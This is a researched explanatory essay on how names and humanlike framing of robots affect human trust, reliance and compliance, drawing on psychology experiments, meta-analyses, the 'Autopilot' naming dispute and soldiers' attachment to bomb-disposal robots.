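# How naming and anthropomorphizing robots changes human trust and compliance

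## What do naming and anthropomorphizing mean, and how is trust measured?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, especially a mind that thinks or feels, to something that is not human. People do it to storms, pets and cars, and they readily do it to robots and talking software. Suppose a hospital buys a wheeled robot to carry medicines. On one ward, the manager introduces it as "the transport unit". When the robot moves to the next ward, the manager there says, "This is Rosa, she'll be bringing your medicines." Its software and error rate are the same on both wards. Will the second group of nurses protect the robot from rough handling, give it more work, do what it asks, follow it when it goes the wrong way, or blame it less when a dose goes missing? Psychologists and roboticists have studied questions like these for more than thirty years.

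Anthropomorphism can refer to a robot's design or to an observer's response. Engineers who call a robot anthropomorphic usually mean that it has a humanlike design feature, such as a face or a voice. Psychologists mean something that the observer does. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines anthropomorphism as reading humanlike characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions into the real or imagined behaviour of a nonhuman agent. Either can occur without the other. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley teaches, describes a driverless car whose front end Google shaped like a wide-eyed face, but a passenger could ride in it and see only a car. The same article mentions drivers who pet the dashboard of an ordinary car and plead with it to start. A face, a voice, a gender, a life story or a personal name is best thought of as a humanlike cue, which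 may or may not lead people to anthropomorphize. Researchers use the term framing for changing only the introduction, as the second manager did.

### Kinds of name

A personal name, such as Rosa, Frank or Iris, identifies an individual. A role label, such as "Emergency Guide Robot", describes a function and fits any machine that performs it. A brand name covers a whole product line and seems to do little on its own to suggest a person. In research recounted by Chicago Booth, Ann McGill and Pankaj Aggarwal showed students car advertisements in which the front of the car seemed to smile or frown. Some were written as if the car were speaking ("Hi! I am Lexus"), and others described the Lexus in the third person. The smile made people like the car more when the car "spoke". In the third-person version, it made them no more likely to see the car as human, although both versions used the brand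 name. A name can also fall between these types. Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, has a name like a pet's, but every unit sold shares it.

It also matters who does the naming. Clocky's maker named it, while a very isolated British woman who had fallen in love with her sound system named it "Jake." In a case like hers, the name probably results from the attachment, or at least develops alongside it. A survey finding that owners who name their robots also treat them better would therefore not be evidence enough that naming causes the better treatment. To test that, an experimenter has to choose at random which machines get names.

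### Why people anthropomorphize

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo propose three factors to explain why the tendency to anthropomorphize varies so much. Elicited agent knowledge is what people know about other people, which a humanlike cue can bring to mind. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what is going on around one. Sociality motivation is the wish for company. Some of the theory's predictions have held up in experiments that Chicago Booth describes. Lonelier people ascribed more human traits to gadgets such as Clocky, and people were more likely to anthropomorphize products that behaved unpredictably. The theory does not treat names separately, but a natural reading is that a personal name works through the first factor, by calling up knowledge of people. If so, a name should matter more to a lonely user, or with a machine that behaves unpredictably.

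*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found that people's ratings of mental capacities fell into two groups. These were experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and agency, which includes self-control, planning, memory and thought. The study collected 2,399 online surveys in which respondents compared thirteen characters, two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey concerned either one of eighteen mental capacities, such as which character was more able to feel pain, or a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Theriault and Young (2014) give the robot as a similar case, since people may credit it with complex goals but much less with pain or fear.

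Agency and experience correlated with different moral judgments. Judgments of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Judgments of how painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. If this carries over to machines, a cue that makes a robot seem able to plan should mostly affect blame, and a cue that makes it seem able to feel should mostly affect whether people protect it. But these correlations are based on thirteen characters, only one of which was a machine, and the division into two dimensions is disputed. Kara Weisman and colleagues ran four studies and found three clusters, which they named body, heart and mind, each mixing experience with agency (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2017).

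Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued, more radically, that people can treat a machine socially without attributing a mind to it. They called this idea "computers are social actors", often shortened to CASA. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argued that people respond to computers and television as they do to real people and places because the human brain has not evolved fast enough to do otherwise. Nass described the founding experiment in *Communications of the ACM*. A computer tutored each participant, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. One group evaluated the computer on that same machine, another on a different computer, and a third on paper. People who answered on the same machine rated it more highly, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face, and they firmly denied having been polite. Nass went on to list eight cues that he thought trigger this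 kind of politeness, including language, voice, a face and filling a human role, but not a name.

This account and the three-factor theory make different testable predictions. Reeves and Nass held that everybody responds automatically, whatever their experience with computers. Epley and his colleagues expected the response to depend on the person and the situation. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the politeness experiment using the original scripts, with 132 participants where the original comparison had ten per group. In 1994, the average scores were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. Heyselaar found an average of 5.7 in both conditions.

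The usual way to express such a difference is an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average, and d gives the gap between two groups' averages in units of that spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group when d is 0.2, 69% when it is 0.5 and 79% when it is 0.8. The 1994 result converts to a d of roughly 1.6, twice the conventional value for a large effect, but small samples tend to produce exaggerated effects. The replication found a d of −0.03. Its sample was large enough to detect a medium effect reliably but could have missed a small one.

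Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to technology when it is new and that the response wears off, but the experiment included no new technology for comparison. She also concedes that participants who assume all computers are connected may have been polite on both machines. The tutor had no name, voice or face and referred to itself as "this computer", so the experiment's failure to find a social response is weak evidence about machines that have all three. It does weaken the claim that the response is universal and unaffected by experience. Some researchers have since revised the theory. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a version in which people gradually develop separate social scripts for machines and use these in place of the ones they use with each other.

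*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared how people respond to a machine and to a human who performs equally well. Its effect sizes are a version of d corrected for small samples. People behaved less generously towards machines (−0.65) and attributed less agency (−0.71) and less responsibility (−0.51) to them. Trust hardly differed, with a gap of −0.02 when measured by behaviour and −0.11 when measured by questionnaire, though the evidence was too weak to rule out a modest real difference. So people seem willing to depend on a capable machine about as much as on a capable person, as CASA predicts, but contrary to CASA they seem to feel that they owe the machine less.

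Appearance explained some of the remaining gaps. Machines were rated less competent than humans by 0.61 when the two partners looked different, but by only 0.17 when they looked alike, a gap that was not statistically significant. The setting also mattered. Zhou and colleagues found that machines were clearly less likeable in service encounters, and Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, likewise found that customers on average respond less favourably to AI agents. No study of generative AI met the entry criteria for the larger comparison, so its results describe how people deal with older systems. It also compares machines with humans, rather than a named machine with the same machine unnamed.

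### Trust, reliance, compliance and overtrust

Most researchers use "trust" to mean an attitude, the belief that a machine will do its job competently or act in one's interest when something is at stake. Reliance and compliance are behaviours. Reliance means acting on the machine's output or handing it control, and compliance means doing what it asks or orders. Even specialists conflate these terms. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) notes that robotics has no agreed definition of trust, and quotes a prevalent one that defines it as a kind of reliance.

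An invented case may help. A robot guides visitors through a large building, and at each junction it points left or right. It is correct 60% of the time, and visitors follow it 95% of the time. There are also signs on the walls, which are correct 90% of the time, but hardly anyone looks at them. If the visitors cannot tell the robot's good directions from its bad ones, then over 100 junctions the numbers come out like this:

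| | Visitors follow | Visitors refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is correct (60) | 57 | 3 |
| Robot is wrong (40) | 38 | 2 |

The 38 wrong turnings show overtrust, which means that visitors rely on the robot more than its reliability warrants. The word suggests an attitude, but overtrust is a behaviour, and much of the literature calls it over-reliance. The 95% figure would not show overtrust by itself. Without signs or other clues, visitors would be sensible to follow the robot at every junction, because a robot that is correct 60% of the time still does better than a coin toss.

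Visitors would not do better by following only 60% of the robot's directions to match its accuracy, either. If they chose at random which directions to refuse, then out of every 100 they would follow 36 correct ones and refuse 16 wrong ones. They would take the right turning 52 times, compared with 60 if they always followed the robot. To do better, they need to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, an ability that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, place at the core of "appropriate reliance". They also warn that agreeing with advice is not always relying on it, since a visitor who was going to turn left anyway has not relied on a robot that points left. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed had people make their own decision first, then showed them the advice and let them change their minds.

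Visitors could rely on the robot and still rate their trust in it at three out of seven on a questionnaire. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trust, such as saving time or effort. If the robot says "Leave your bag here" and a visitor does so, the visitor is complying, perhaps out of trust, politeness, or a sense that the building's owners stand behind the order.

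Most studies of trust in automation use questionnaires. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) catalogued thirty measures, including behavioural ones, such as how often people accept advice or take over, and physiological ones, such as heart rate and eye movements. The most common method was a scale the researchers had made up themselves, often a single question about how much the participant trusts the system, which makes results hard to compare. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) finds that reported trust and behaviour generally rise together, though the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Their stated trust differed so much from their use of its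 answers that the experimenters coined the term "trust reliance paradox". If a study finds that naming a robot raises its trust scores, a separate test is therefore needed to show whether people would follow the robot.

### When several cues change at once

The second hospital manager gave the robot a name, a gender by calling it "she", and something like a job by promising that "she" would bring the medicines. If the nurses on that ward then treat the robot better, nobody can tell whether the name, the gender or the job made the difference.

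Much of the research changes several humanlike cues at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a name. In the best-known driving study, the humanlike version of an automated car had a name (Iris), a female voice and a gender, and the plain version had none of them. The experimenters who introduced a small robot as Frank also gave it a life story. Recent work often tests bundles of cues openly, as the title of *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) shows. That is fine for finding out whether a bundle works, which may be all a manufacturer wants to know. But three cues that can each be present or absent make eight possible versions of a machine, and comparing only the fullest with the barest leaves six untested. The whole difference might come from the voice, or the name might have no effect alone but a large one when combined with a voice.

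Another experiment that Chicago Booth reports kept the name the same and varied other human features, so it also cannot show whether a name has an effect. McGill and Maferima Touré-Tillery advertised a dental floss called Max. In one version, the box had eyes and a mouth and spoke to the reader; in the other, it had no human features and the text was in the third person.

Experimenters can attribute an effect to a robot's name only if they change the name alone and keep the voice, face, script and performance the same. Preferably, they would compare the name with a role label as well as with no label, since any label may make a machine easier to talk about. Most personal names also imply a gender, and many suggest an age or nationality, so experimenters would need to test several names before drawing conclusions about naming in general.

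## Does a name by itself change how people treat a robot?

A name by itself probably doesn't change how people treat a robot by much, at least when somebody else has picked the name. Experimenters who name a robot usually give it a personality or a past as well, so when people treat it more gently, the name may have little to do with it. There are two partial exceptions. People seem to see a thing as more like a person when they have named it themselves, and a name that describes what a machine can do, such as "Autopilot", is associated with different beliefs about what people can safely leave to it.

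### Frank and the mallet

*Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) reports an often-cited experiment on the subject, with 101 people recruited through university mailing lists. The participants knew that they were joining a study of how people interact with robots, but not that they would have to hit one. The robot was a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that looks and moves like a bug. Each participant watched it for a while on a table. The experimenter then moved it onto a board, where a hidden magnet held it in place, and handed the participant a mallet with the order to strike. The researchers timed the pause between the order and the blow. If someone refused, they recorded a pause one second longer than the longest they had measured.

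Participants were split into six conditions of 16 to 18 people. The toy moved during the first stage for half of the participants and stayed still for the other half. Within each half, one group read no story. A second group read a short text about Frank, who was friendly but easily distracted, had lived at the Lab for a few months, liked to play and had red as his favourite colour. A third group read about "this object", which had also been around the Lab for a few months, had recently got out of the building and had been "behaving oddly ever since". The experimenter told the second group to strike "Frank" and the other two groups to strike "the object".

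People who had read about Frank hesitated for 5.44 seconds on average, compared with 3.53 seconds for people with no story. This does not look like a naming effect, because people who had read about the unnamed object hesitated slightly longer, for 6.06 seconds.

The group that read Frank's story differed from the group with no story in many ways besides the name. They read "he" and "his", learned about a temperament and some tastes, heard the name again in the order to strike, and spent time reading about the toy before they had to hit it. People also hesitated after reading the object story, which left out the name, the pronoun and the personality. To isolate the name, the researchers would have needed a group that read Frank's story with "this robot" in place of "Frank", or a group that heard only "This is Frank." They set out to test a name and a "personified backstory" together, and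 their conclusions are about stories.

The experiment does not rule out a naming effect either. The difference between the two stories was not statistically significant, but each story had only about 34 readers, and an experiment with groups of that size would miss a medium-sized effect nearly half the time. The stories also differed in more than whether they included Frank. The object story described an escape and some odd behaviour, which might make a person wary of the toy or curious about it, and either reaction could make them slower to strike it with the mallet.

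Even the effect of having a story is less certain than the averages suggest. Darling and colleagues compared each story with no story and got p-values just under 0.045 and 0.047. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the story had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. But these tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the possibility that a story makes people quicker to strike, would roughly double both p-values, raising them above 0.05.

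Separating the moving toys from the still ones gives a firmer result. These are the average pauses with the two stories pooled:

| | Toy stayed still | Toy moved |
|---|---|---|
| Frank or object story | 6.45 s | 5.05 s |
| No story | 2.58 s | 4.44 s |

The gap between a story and no story is large with the still toy, and it remains statistically significant after correcting for the researchers' four comparisons. The gap is small with the moving toy and could easily be chance. The researchers had to combine Frank with the nameless object to get these figures, so the paper's best-supported result is about having any story at all.

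Overall, people hesitated no longer over a moving toy than over a still one (4.84 seconds against 5.13), contrary to what the researchers had expected. This may be because some participants disliked bugs, or because the toy's very simple movements disappointed people whom the story had led to expect more. If the second explanation is right, a robot's behaviour can cancel the effect of its introduction, and an introduction should matter most for a robot that doesn't move.

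Participants also filled in a questionnaire about empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those who scored in the upper half hesitated for 6.39 seconds, and those in the lower half for 3.55. Among people who saw the still toy, hesitation rose with empathic concern if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they had read nothing (−0.12). This makes it more likely that the pause was at least partly sympathy, since more compassionate people would have had no obvious reason to pause longer if the toy's expensive look were the only cause. But this analysis also pooled the stories. One participant reported sympathy for "him" because the participant had also been at the Lab for only a few months. The pronoun fits Frank's story, but both stories mention the stay of a few months.

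### Donations, petitions and putting the robot away

In *Anthropomorphizing Robots*, Onnasch and Roesler (2019) gave people either a humanlike or a functional description of NAO, a small humanoid robot, before they did a task with it. Afterwards, participants could donate money to save the robot from malfunctioning. In the first study, people who had read the humanlike description gave less than those who had read the functional one. In the second, the researchers also explained what the robot contributed to the task, and the difference disappeared.

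Onnasch and Roesler suspected that the humanlike description had hidden the practical reason for a repair. That seems plausible, because readers can learn about a robot's character without learning why it needs to work. If so, the lower donations had little to do with people's feelings about humanlike machines. Consistent with this, the description did not make NAO seem more humanlike in either study.

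The same thing happened with a robot called Charlie. *Feeling with a robot* describes an online experiment in which 180 people solved a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, by following a robot's moves on video. Half saw Pepper, a humanoid robot, and half saw Panda, an industrial robot arm. The researchers introduced the robot either as Charlie, with "he" and a story about playing board games with friends, or as "the robot", with a list of technical features. Afterward, participants could write in a guestbook for the robot, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or move on.

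Of the 90 people who had met Charlie, 57 wrote in the guestbook or signed the petition, compared with 54 of the 90 who had met "the robot". Charlie scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about empathy, by 2.06 to 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant (d of roughly 0.27). The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. People were no more likely to call Charlie a team member than a tool, and they did not see Charlie's abilities as more humanlike. Several participants still used the name readily, and one explained a choice by saying that it would let Charlie have more fun in future. Using a robot's name is therefore poor evidence of how someone will treat the robot.

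In these experiments, the description did not make people see the robot as more humanlike. If a name is supposed to improve how people treat a robot by making it seem more like a person, the experiments could not test whether that perception leads to better treatment. The null results from NAO and Charlie suggest that a paragraph of text often cannot make a robot seem humanlike, not that people would be indifferent to a robot that did.

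A robot's description may matter less once people interact with it. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) compared two descriptions of the robot NAO that gave the same facts but implied more or less of a mind. Among 77 people who saw only a picture and a description online, the description implying more of a mind raised ratings of the robot's mental capacities by a d of 0.763, close to a large effect. In a laboratory, 99 students read the same descriptions and then played the Tower of Hanoi with a real NAO in a session of about 25 minutes. Their ratings differed by only about 0.24, which was not statistically significant. Moral concern for the robot averaged 5.12 with one description and 5.13 with the other.

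Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a few sentences of introduction have less effect when the robot is in the room, because people have so many other things to judge it by. They thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, and the difference between the online and laboratory effects was not quite significant (p = 0.069). The laboratory participants were also students at a Swedish university, while the online ones were paid workers from English-speaking countries. Still, the possible explanation is a good reason to be careful with studies in which people only read about a robot. One such study, by Nijssen and colleagues (2019), is among the better evidence that humanlike descriptions change how people treat robots. According to *Feeling with a robot*, people were less willing, in an imaginary scenario, to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans when they had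 read a humanlike description of it, whatever the robot looked like.

How people respond to a robot seems to depend more on the person than on how the robot is introduced. In the Charlie experiment, a participant's general tendency to anthropomorphize technology accounted for about 10% of the variation in empathy. In the laboratory study with NAO, people who credited the robot with more of a mind also showed it more moral concern, with a correlation of about 0.4. Both results are correlations, so neither proves that seeing a mind in a robot causes the concern. But they fit Epley and his colleagues' view that anthropomorphism depends a good deal on the observer.

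Introducing a robot to children as a friend did not produce the predicted differences in another experiment that *Feeling with a robot* recounts. Westlund and colleagues (2016) introduced the robot to some children as a friend and to others as a robot, using "it". Partway through a game, an adult asked each child to put the robot away in a box, and the researchers asked whether it should be allowed to finish playing. Several children agreed to put the robot away because it was tired and the box was its home, and several explained that adults are allowed to put robots away. The adult's authority may have outweighed any effect of the word "friend".

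Two experiments tested whether a sad story changes how people respond to a robot, but neither compared a named robot with an unnamed one. *Empathy in Child-Robot Interaction* (2025), a preregistered experiment at ETH Zurich, gave 73 children aged 7 to 15 either a sad or a neutral story about a robot. The story had no overall effect on their empathy for the robot. Girls showed more empathy than boys after the neutral story but not after the sad one. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024), an online experiment with 220 adults, a robot grew steadily worse at a shopping task. Participants were more willing to help when the robot told a sad story. The experiments differed in age group, setting and measures, so it is hard to say why their results diverged.

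### What the pooled studies show

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. The average effect across all kinds of humanlike cues was medium (d = 0.501). The average was 0.054 in studies that changed only the framing of the robot and 0.703 in studies that combined several cues.

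The average person who got the humanlike description scored higher than only about 52% of those who did not (d = 0.054). For combined cues, the figure is 76%. A manufacturer can therefore expect a noticeable response on average from giving a robot a face, a voice and a name, but cannot count on one from rewriting the introduction alone.

The estimate for framing is imprecise, however. Its interval, roughly the range of true averages that are plausible given the data, runs from −0.306 to 0.414, so humanlike framing could help by almost a medium amount or do some harm. The estimate for combined cues is well above that range. But the other cues may not account for the whole gap, because the studies that combined cues may also have used different robots, tasks and questionnaires.

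The descriptions of Charlie and Frank included a name, a pronoun and a life story, but a study of framing may use any mixture of these or leave out the name, so even a precise estimate of the effect of framing would not be an estimate of the effect of names.

Results also vary considerably around the studies' averages, which statisticians call heterogeneity. An average near zero can mean that framing has no effect anywhere, or that it helps in some circumstances and hurts in others. The individual experiments suggest some of both. Charlie's introduction made almost no difference to what people did, and *Investigating the impact of anthropomorphic framing*, an online study of delivery robots with 189 participants, found no difference in general acceptance. NAO's humanlike description reduced donations, while the study of imaginary sacrifices found the opposite effect. These experiments measured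 different things, including hesitation before hitting a robot, donations and questionnaire answers, so there is little reason to expect a description to affect them all equally. Onnasch and Roesler wrote both the donation study and, with Manzey, the meta-analysis, but Wallkötter's group independently found a similarly weak effect.

Circumstances seem to matter in factories. *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots* (Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel, 2022) tested descriptions of a cobot, a robot that works alongside people, on factory workers who had no experience with one. The descriptions varied in how humanlike the robot sounded, and the study also addressed whether it would work with employees or compete with them. Humanlike wording raised trust only among workers who saw the relationship as cooperative. Kopp and colleagues suggest that people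 react differently to losing a job to something humanlike than to losing it to a machine. On the hospital ward, the name Rosa might therefore increase trust among nurses who expect the robot to help them, but not among those who expect it to replace them.

Kopp and colleagues also found that giving workers any information about the cobot tended to raise trust, perhaps because reading about it let them imagine working with it. When a study compares a humanlike description with no description, part of the difference may therefore come from having read something. The comparison of Frank with a toy that had no story has the same problem. Kopp and colleagues also measured initial trust, before anyone had worked with the robot, and the laboratory results with NAO suggest that such effects may not last once the work begins.

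### Names people choose themselves

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers picked the name, but outside the laboratory users often do. People name their robot vacuum cleaners, and *Feeling with a robot* quotes a bomb-disposal technician who had called his unit's robot Elly.

*Anthropomorphism and the influence of naming of objects* (Schorn, Horchler and Oberhofer, 2023) describes an online experiment about objects and appliances that compared a personal name participants chose, a personal name chosen in advance, a brand name and no name. Participants then answered questions such as whether they would buy the object or have it repaired. Names that participants chose themselves produced the most anthropomorphism, scoring significantly higher than at least one of the alternatives.

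This result is weaker than it may sound, because "at least one" doesn't specify which alternative the self-chosen name beat. If it beat the personal name chosen in advance, then choosing the name made the difference. But if it beat only the absence of a name, any personal name might have done as well. The participants were also answering questions about objects online, and what people say they would spend on repairs may not match what they do when a real machine breaks down.

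Choosing a robot's name might matter, though, because the person has to look at one particular machine and think about what suits it, and by then has already begun to treat it as an individual. Someone who reads the name on a label doesn't have to do this. If choosing does matter, the experiments with Frank and Charlie may underestimate the effect of a name in homes and workplaces where people name their own robots. They may still give a fair picture of what happens when a company names its product. Nurses who voted on their robot's name might come to feel differently about it from nurses whose manager announced that it was Rosa.

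The experiment also helps separate the effect of naming from the fondness that often leads people to name things, because the naming came first. A fuller test would give participants real robots, randomly assign some participants to name theirs, and track how all of them treated their robots over several weeks.

### Names that promise a capability

Names like Frank and Charlie give people almost no information about what a machine can do, while a name like "Autopilot" seems to describe its abilities. Carmakers have used such descriptive names for Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Because the driver has to be ready to take over, a name that encourages too much confidence could be dangerous.

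*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covered five systems then on the market: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each driver was asked about two of the names, chosen at random, so about 800 people responded to each. The interviewers gave no other information, not even the make of car. They asked whether various activities would be safe while the system was operating, and for every activity, the share of drivers who said yes was highest for "Autopilot". According to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*, 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% for ProPilot Assist and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist.

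This survey is a cleaner test of a name than any of the robot experiments, because only the name changed. With 800 answers per name, a gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be chance. However, although the interviewers did not mention Tesla, many drivers would have recognized Autopilot as Tesla's system and may have been responding to its reputation as much as to the word. Answers for the other four names were much closer to one another. The survey also measured beliefs about what is safe, so it cannot show how many people would take their hands off the wheel.

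A driving study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) comes closer to measuring behaviour. Ninety people drove the same vehicle after a short training session. As AAA describes it, half learned that the driving system was called "AutonoDrive" and heard an upbeat account of its abilities and convenience. The other half learned that it was called "DriveAssist" and heard more about its limits and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident and more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. Many of the differences in understanding and confidence persisted after the drive, and some grew.

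Five seconds is a long time in a moving car, and a survey cannot detect this kind of effect. But the experimenters changed the training along with the name, and the training probably had the stronger influence because it described in detail what the system could and could not do, while the name only hinted at it. Driving a real car did not correct people's inflated idea of its abilities, even though an hour with a real robot seems to be more than enough to erase the effect of a description of its mind. One reason may be that a driver-assistance system works well most of the time, so people have few chances to find out where it fails during an ordinary drive.

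California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a sentence on its website about trips that needed "no action" from the person in the driver's seat. The department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the terms was misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect.

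Tesla objected that "not one single customer" had come forward to report a problem, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The objection has some force, because a finding that a term is misleading doesn't measure its effect on what drivers did. But a lack of complaints also proves little, because a driver who overestimates a system based on its name has no reason to complain until something goes wrong, and may not blame the name even then.

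Tesla complied anyway, discontinuing its Autopilot product in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). On 17 February, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would avoid suspension. Tesla had already changed its other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which keeps the claim of full self-driving but adds a limit in brackets. It is unclear whether drivers take much notice of the bracketed word. In Teoh's survey, "ProPilot Assist" drew fewer risky answers than "Autopilot", so a modest second word may help, but the two names also differ in how well known they are.

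## How attached do soldiers become to bomb-disposal robots?

Soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots often grow fond of them, but there is little sign that they put a robot's safety ahead of a person's. The evidence is thin because most of it comes from one set of interviews and from stories in the press and online. Unlike the people who met Frank and Charlie in experiments, these soldiers usually chose the names themselves, often worked with the same machine for months, and might die if it failed.

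### What the robots do

The military calls this work explosive ordnance disposal, or EOD. An EOD robot is a small vehicle with cameras and, on many models, a gripping arm. It makes hardly any decisions of its own. An operator steers it from a safe distance, inspects the suspected bomb through the cameras, and may use the arm to pull the device apart or place an explosive charge. If the robot breaks down or can't do the job, somebody has to put on a bomb suit and walk to the bomb. According to University of Washington Magazine, that person is usually the team leader rather than the robot's operator.

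American forces invaded Iraq without any ground robots. They had 150 there by the end of 2004 and about 12,000 by the end of 2008, according to Brookings' *Military robots and the laws of war*. Homemade bombs drove much of the demand, and in 2007 they caused more than 70% of American combat casualties in Iraq.

### What the operators said

The main study of these soldiers is Carpenter's doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013). She interviewed 23 American EOD personnel, 22 men and one woman, for about an hour each, asking about their training, their daily work, and how they felt about the robot they had worked with the longest.

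All of them defined a robot as a tool or a machine, but many also described treating it as something more. An Army sergeant whom Carpenter calls Brady named his team's robot Elly. He called it "honey" while using it to take bombs apart, and said the robots were almost part of the family. Wade named his robot Fido because he looked after it as he would a dog, and a colleague, Edison, named his Ed and wrote the name on its arm. Towards the end of their tour, Connor's team slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle. The youngest of them named it Danielle, so that he would "have a woman to cuddle with at night". A bomb later destroyed Danielle. The team also named robots after film stars and musicians, and voted on the names.

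These may not be the robots' real names, since University of Washington Magazine reports that Carpenter had to change the nicknames to protect the soldiers' privacy. Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a university press release, adds that soldiers usually named a robot after a celebrity or a current wife or girlfriend, and never after an ex. The detail about exes may have started as a joke. Jed, a Navy team leader, told Carpenter that the married men he worked with had male robots and the two single men had female ones. He didn't know whether the single men had ex-girlfriends in mind, but he laughed and said he guessed not, because they took good care of the robots.

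Some soldiers saw their robots as part of themselves, even when they had named them. Edison gave his robot his own name, and another soldier described a robot as an extension of his hands. Some operators told Carpenter that they could tell who was driving a robot by the way it moved, and some felt that its failures reflected badly on them. These soldiers were attached to their robots, but this is not anthropomorphism in the strict sense, because the only mind they saw in the robot was the operator's. Carpenter cites research by Groom and colleagues (2009) suggesting that people more readily see a robot as an extension of themselves when it looks less human. If so, giving EOD robots more humanlike bodies could weaken this kind of attachment, even if it made people more likely to see the robots as companions.

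When a bomb destroyed a robot, the soldiers had mixed feelings. Jed was angry that somebody had blown it up, partly because he was now a step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He also felt a little melancholy, but he was mostly happy that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben, an Air Force sergeant, described a sense of loss but said it was nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were wounded. He also remembered that the day after a bomb wrecked a friend's robot, a sign reading "Why did you kill me?" appeared at the base as a joke, with the friend's name on it.

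When Carpenter was writing, the US military classified both its dogs and its robots as equipment, but people were campaigning passionately to reclassify the dogs. A spokesman for Lackland Air Force Base said that a handler could walk away from a damaged tank but never from a dog. Brady, by contrast, doubted that he would miss a particular robot, because his team had spares.

The soldiers' affection for the robots also didn't mean they trusted them. Aaron, an Army sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards their robots, it was anger and frustration, because the machines kept losing radio contact and sometimes spun in circles for no reason he could find. Mino, in the Air Force, never had much confidence in his robot. Carpenter concludes that interviewees might treat a robot socially in some situations but didn't judge its abilities as they would a person's. She calls this mixture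 of reliance, irritation and half-joking affection the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma".

### Funerals, medals and a distressed colonel

The best-known story about soldiers and robots is the funeral of Boomer, a 30-pound MARCbot robot. *Requiem for a War Robot* (González, 2022) describes soldiers and Marines around an open grave at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, in 114-degree heat. A bugle sounds "Taps" and a soldier fires a 21-gun salute. The troops have awarded Boomer a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart, the medal for those wounded or killed in action.

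Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* quotes a much shorter version from an anonymous Reddit post. According to the post, some infantrymen the writer had worked with lost a MARCbot, gave it the same two medals and buried it at Taji with a 21-gun salute, which upset some people. The writer doesn't mention having been at the funeral. The post dates from 2013, when Carpenter's research was in the news. González may have confused the date of the post with the date of the funeral, since he gives 2013 as the year of the medals and American troops had withdrawn from Iraq at the end of 2011.

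Other outlets changed the story too. University of Washington Magazine placed Taji in Tajikistan, and The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* mentioned multiple 21-gun salutes. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* was more careful and credited the story to a Reddit user.

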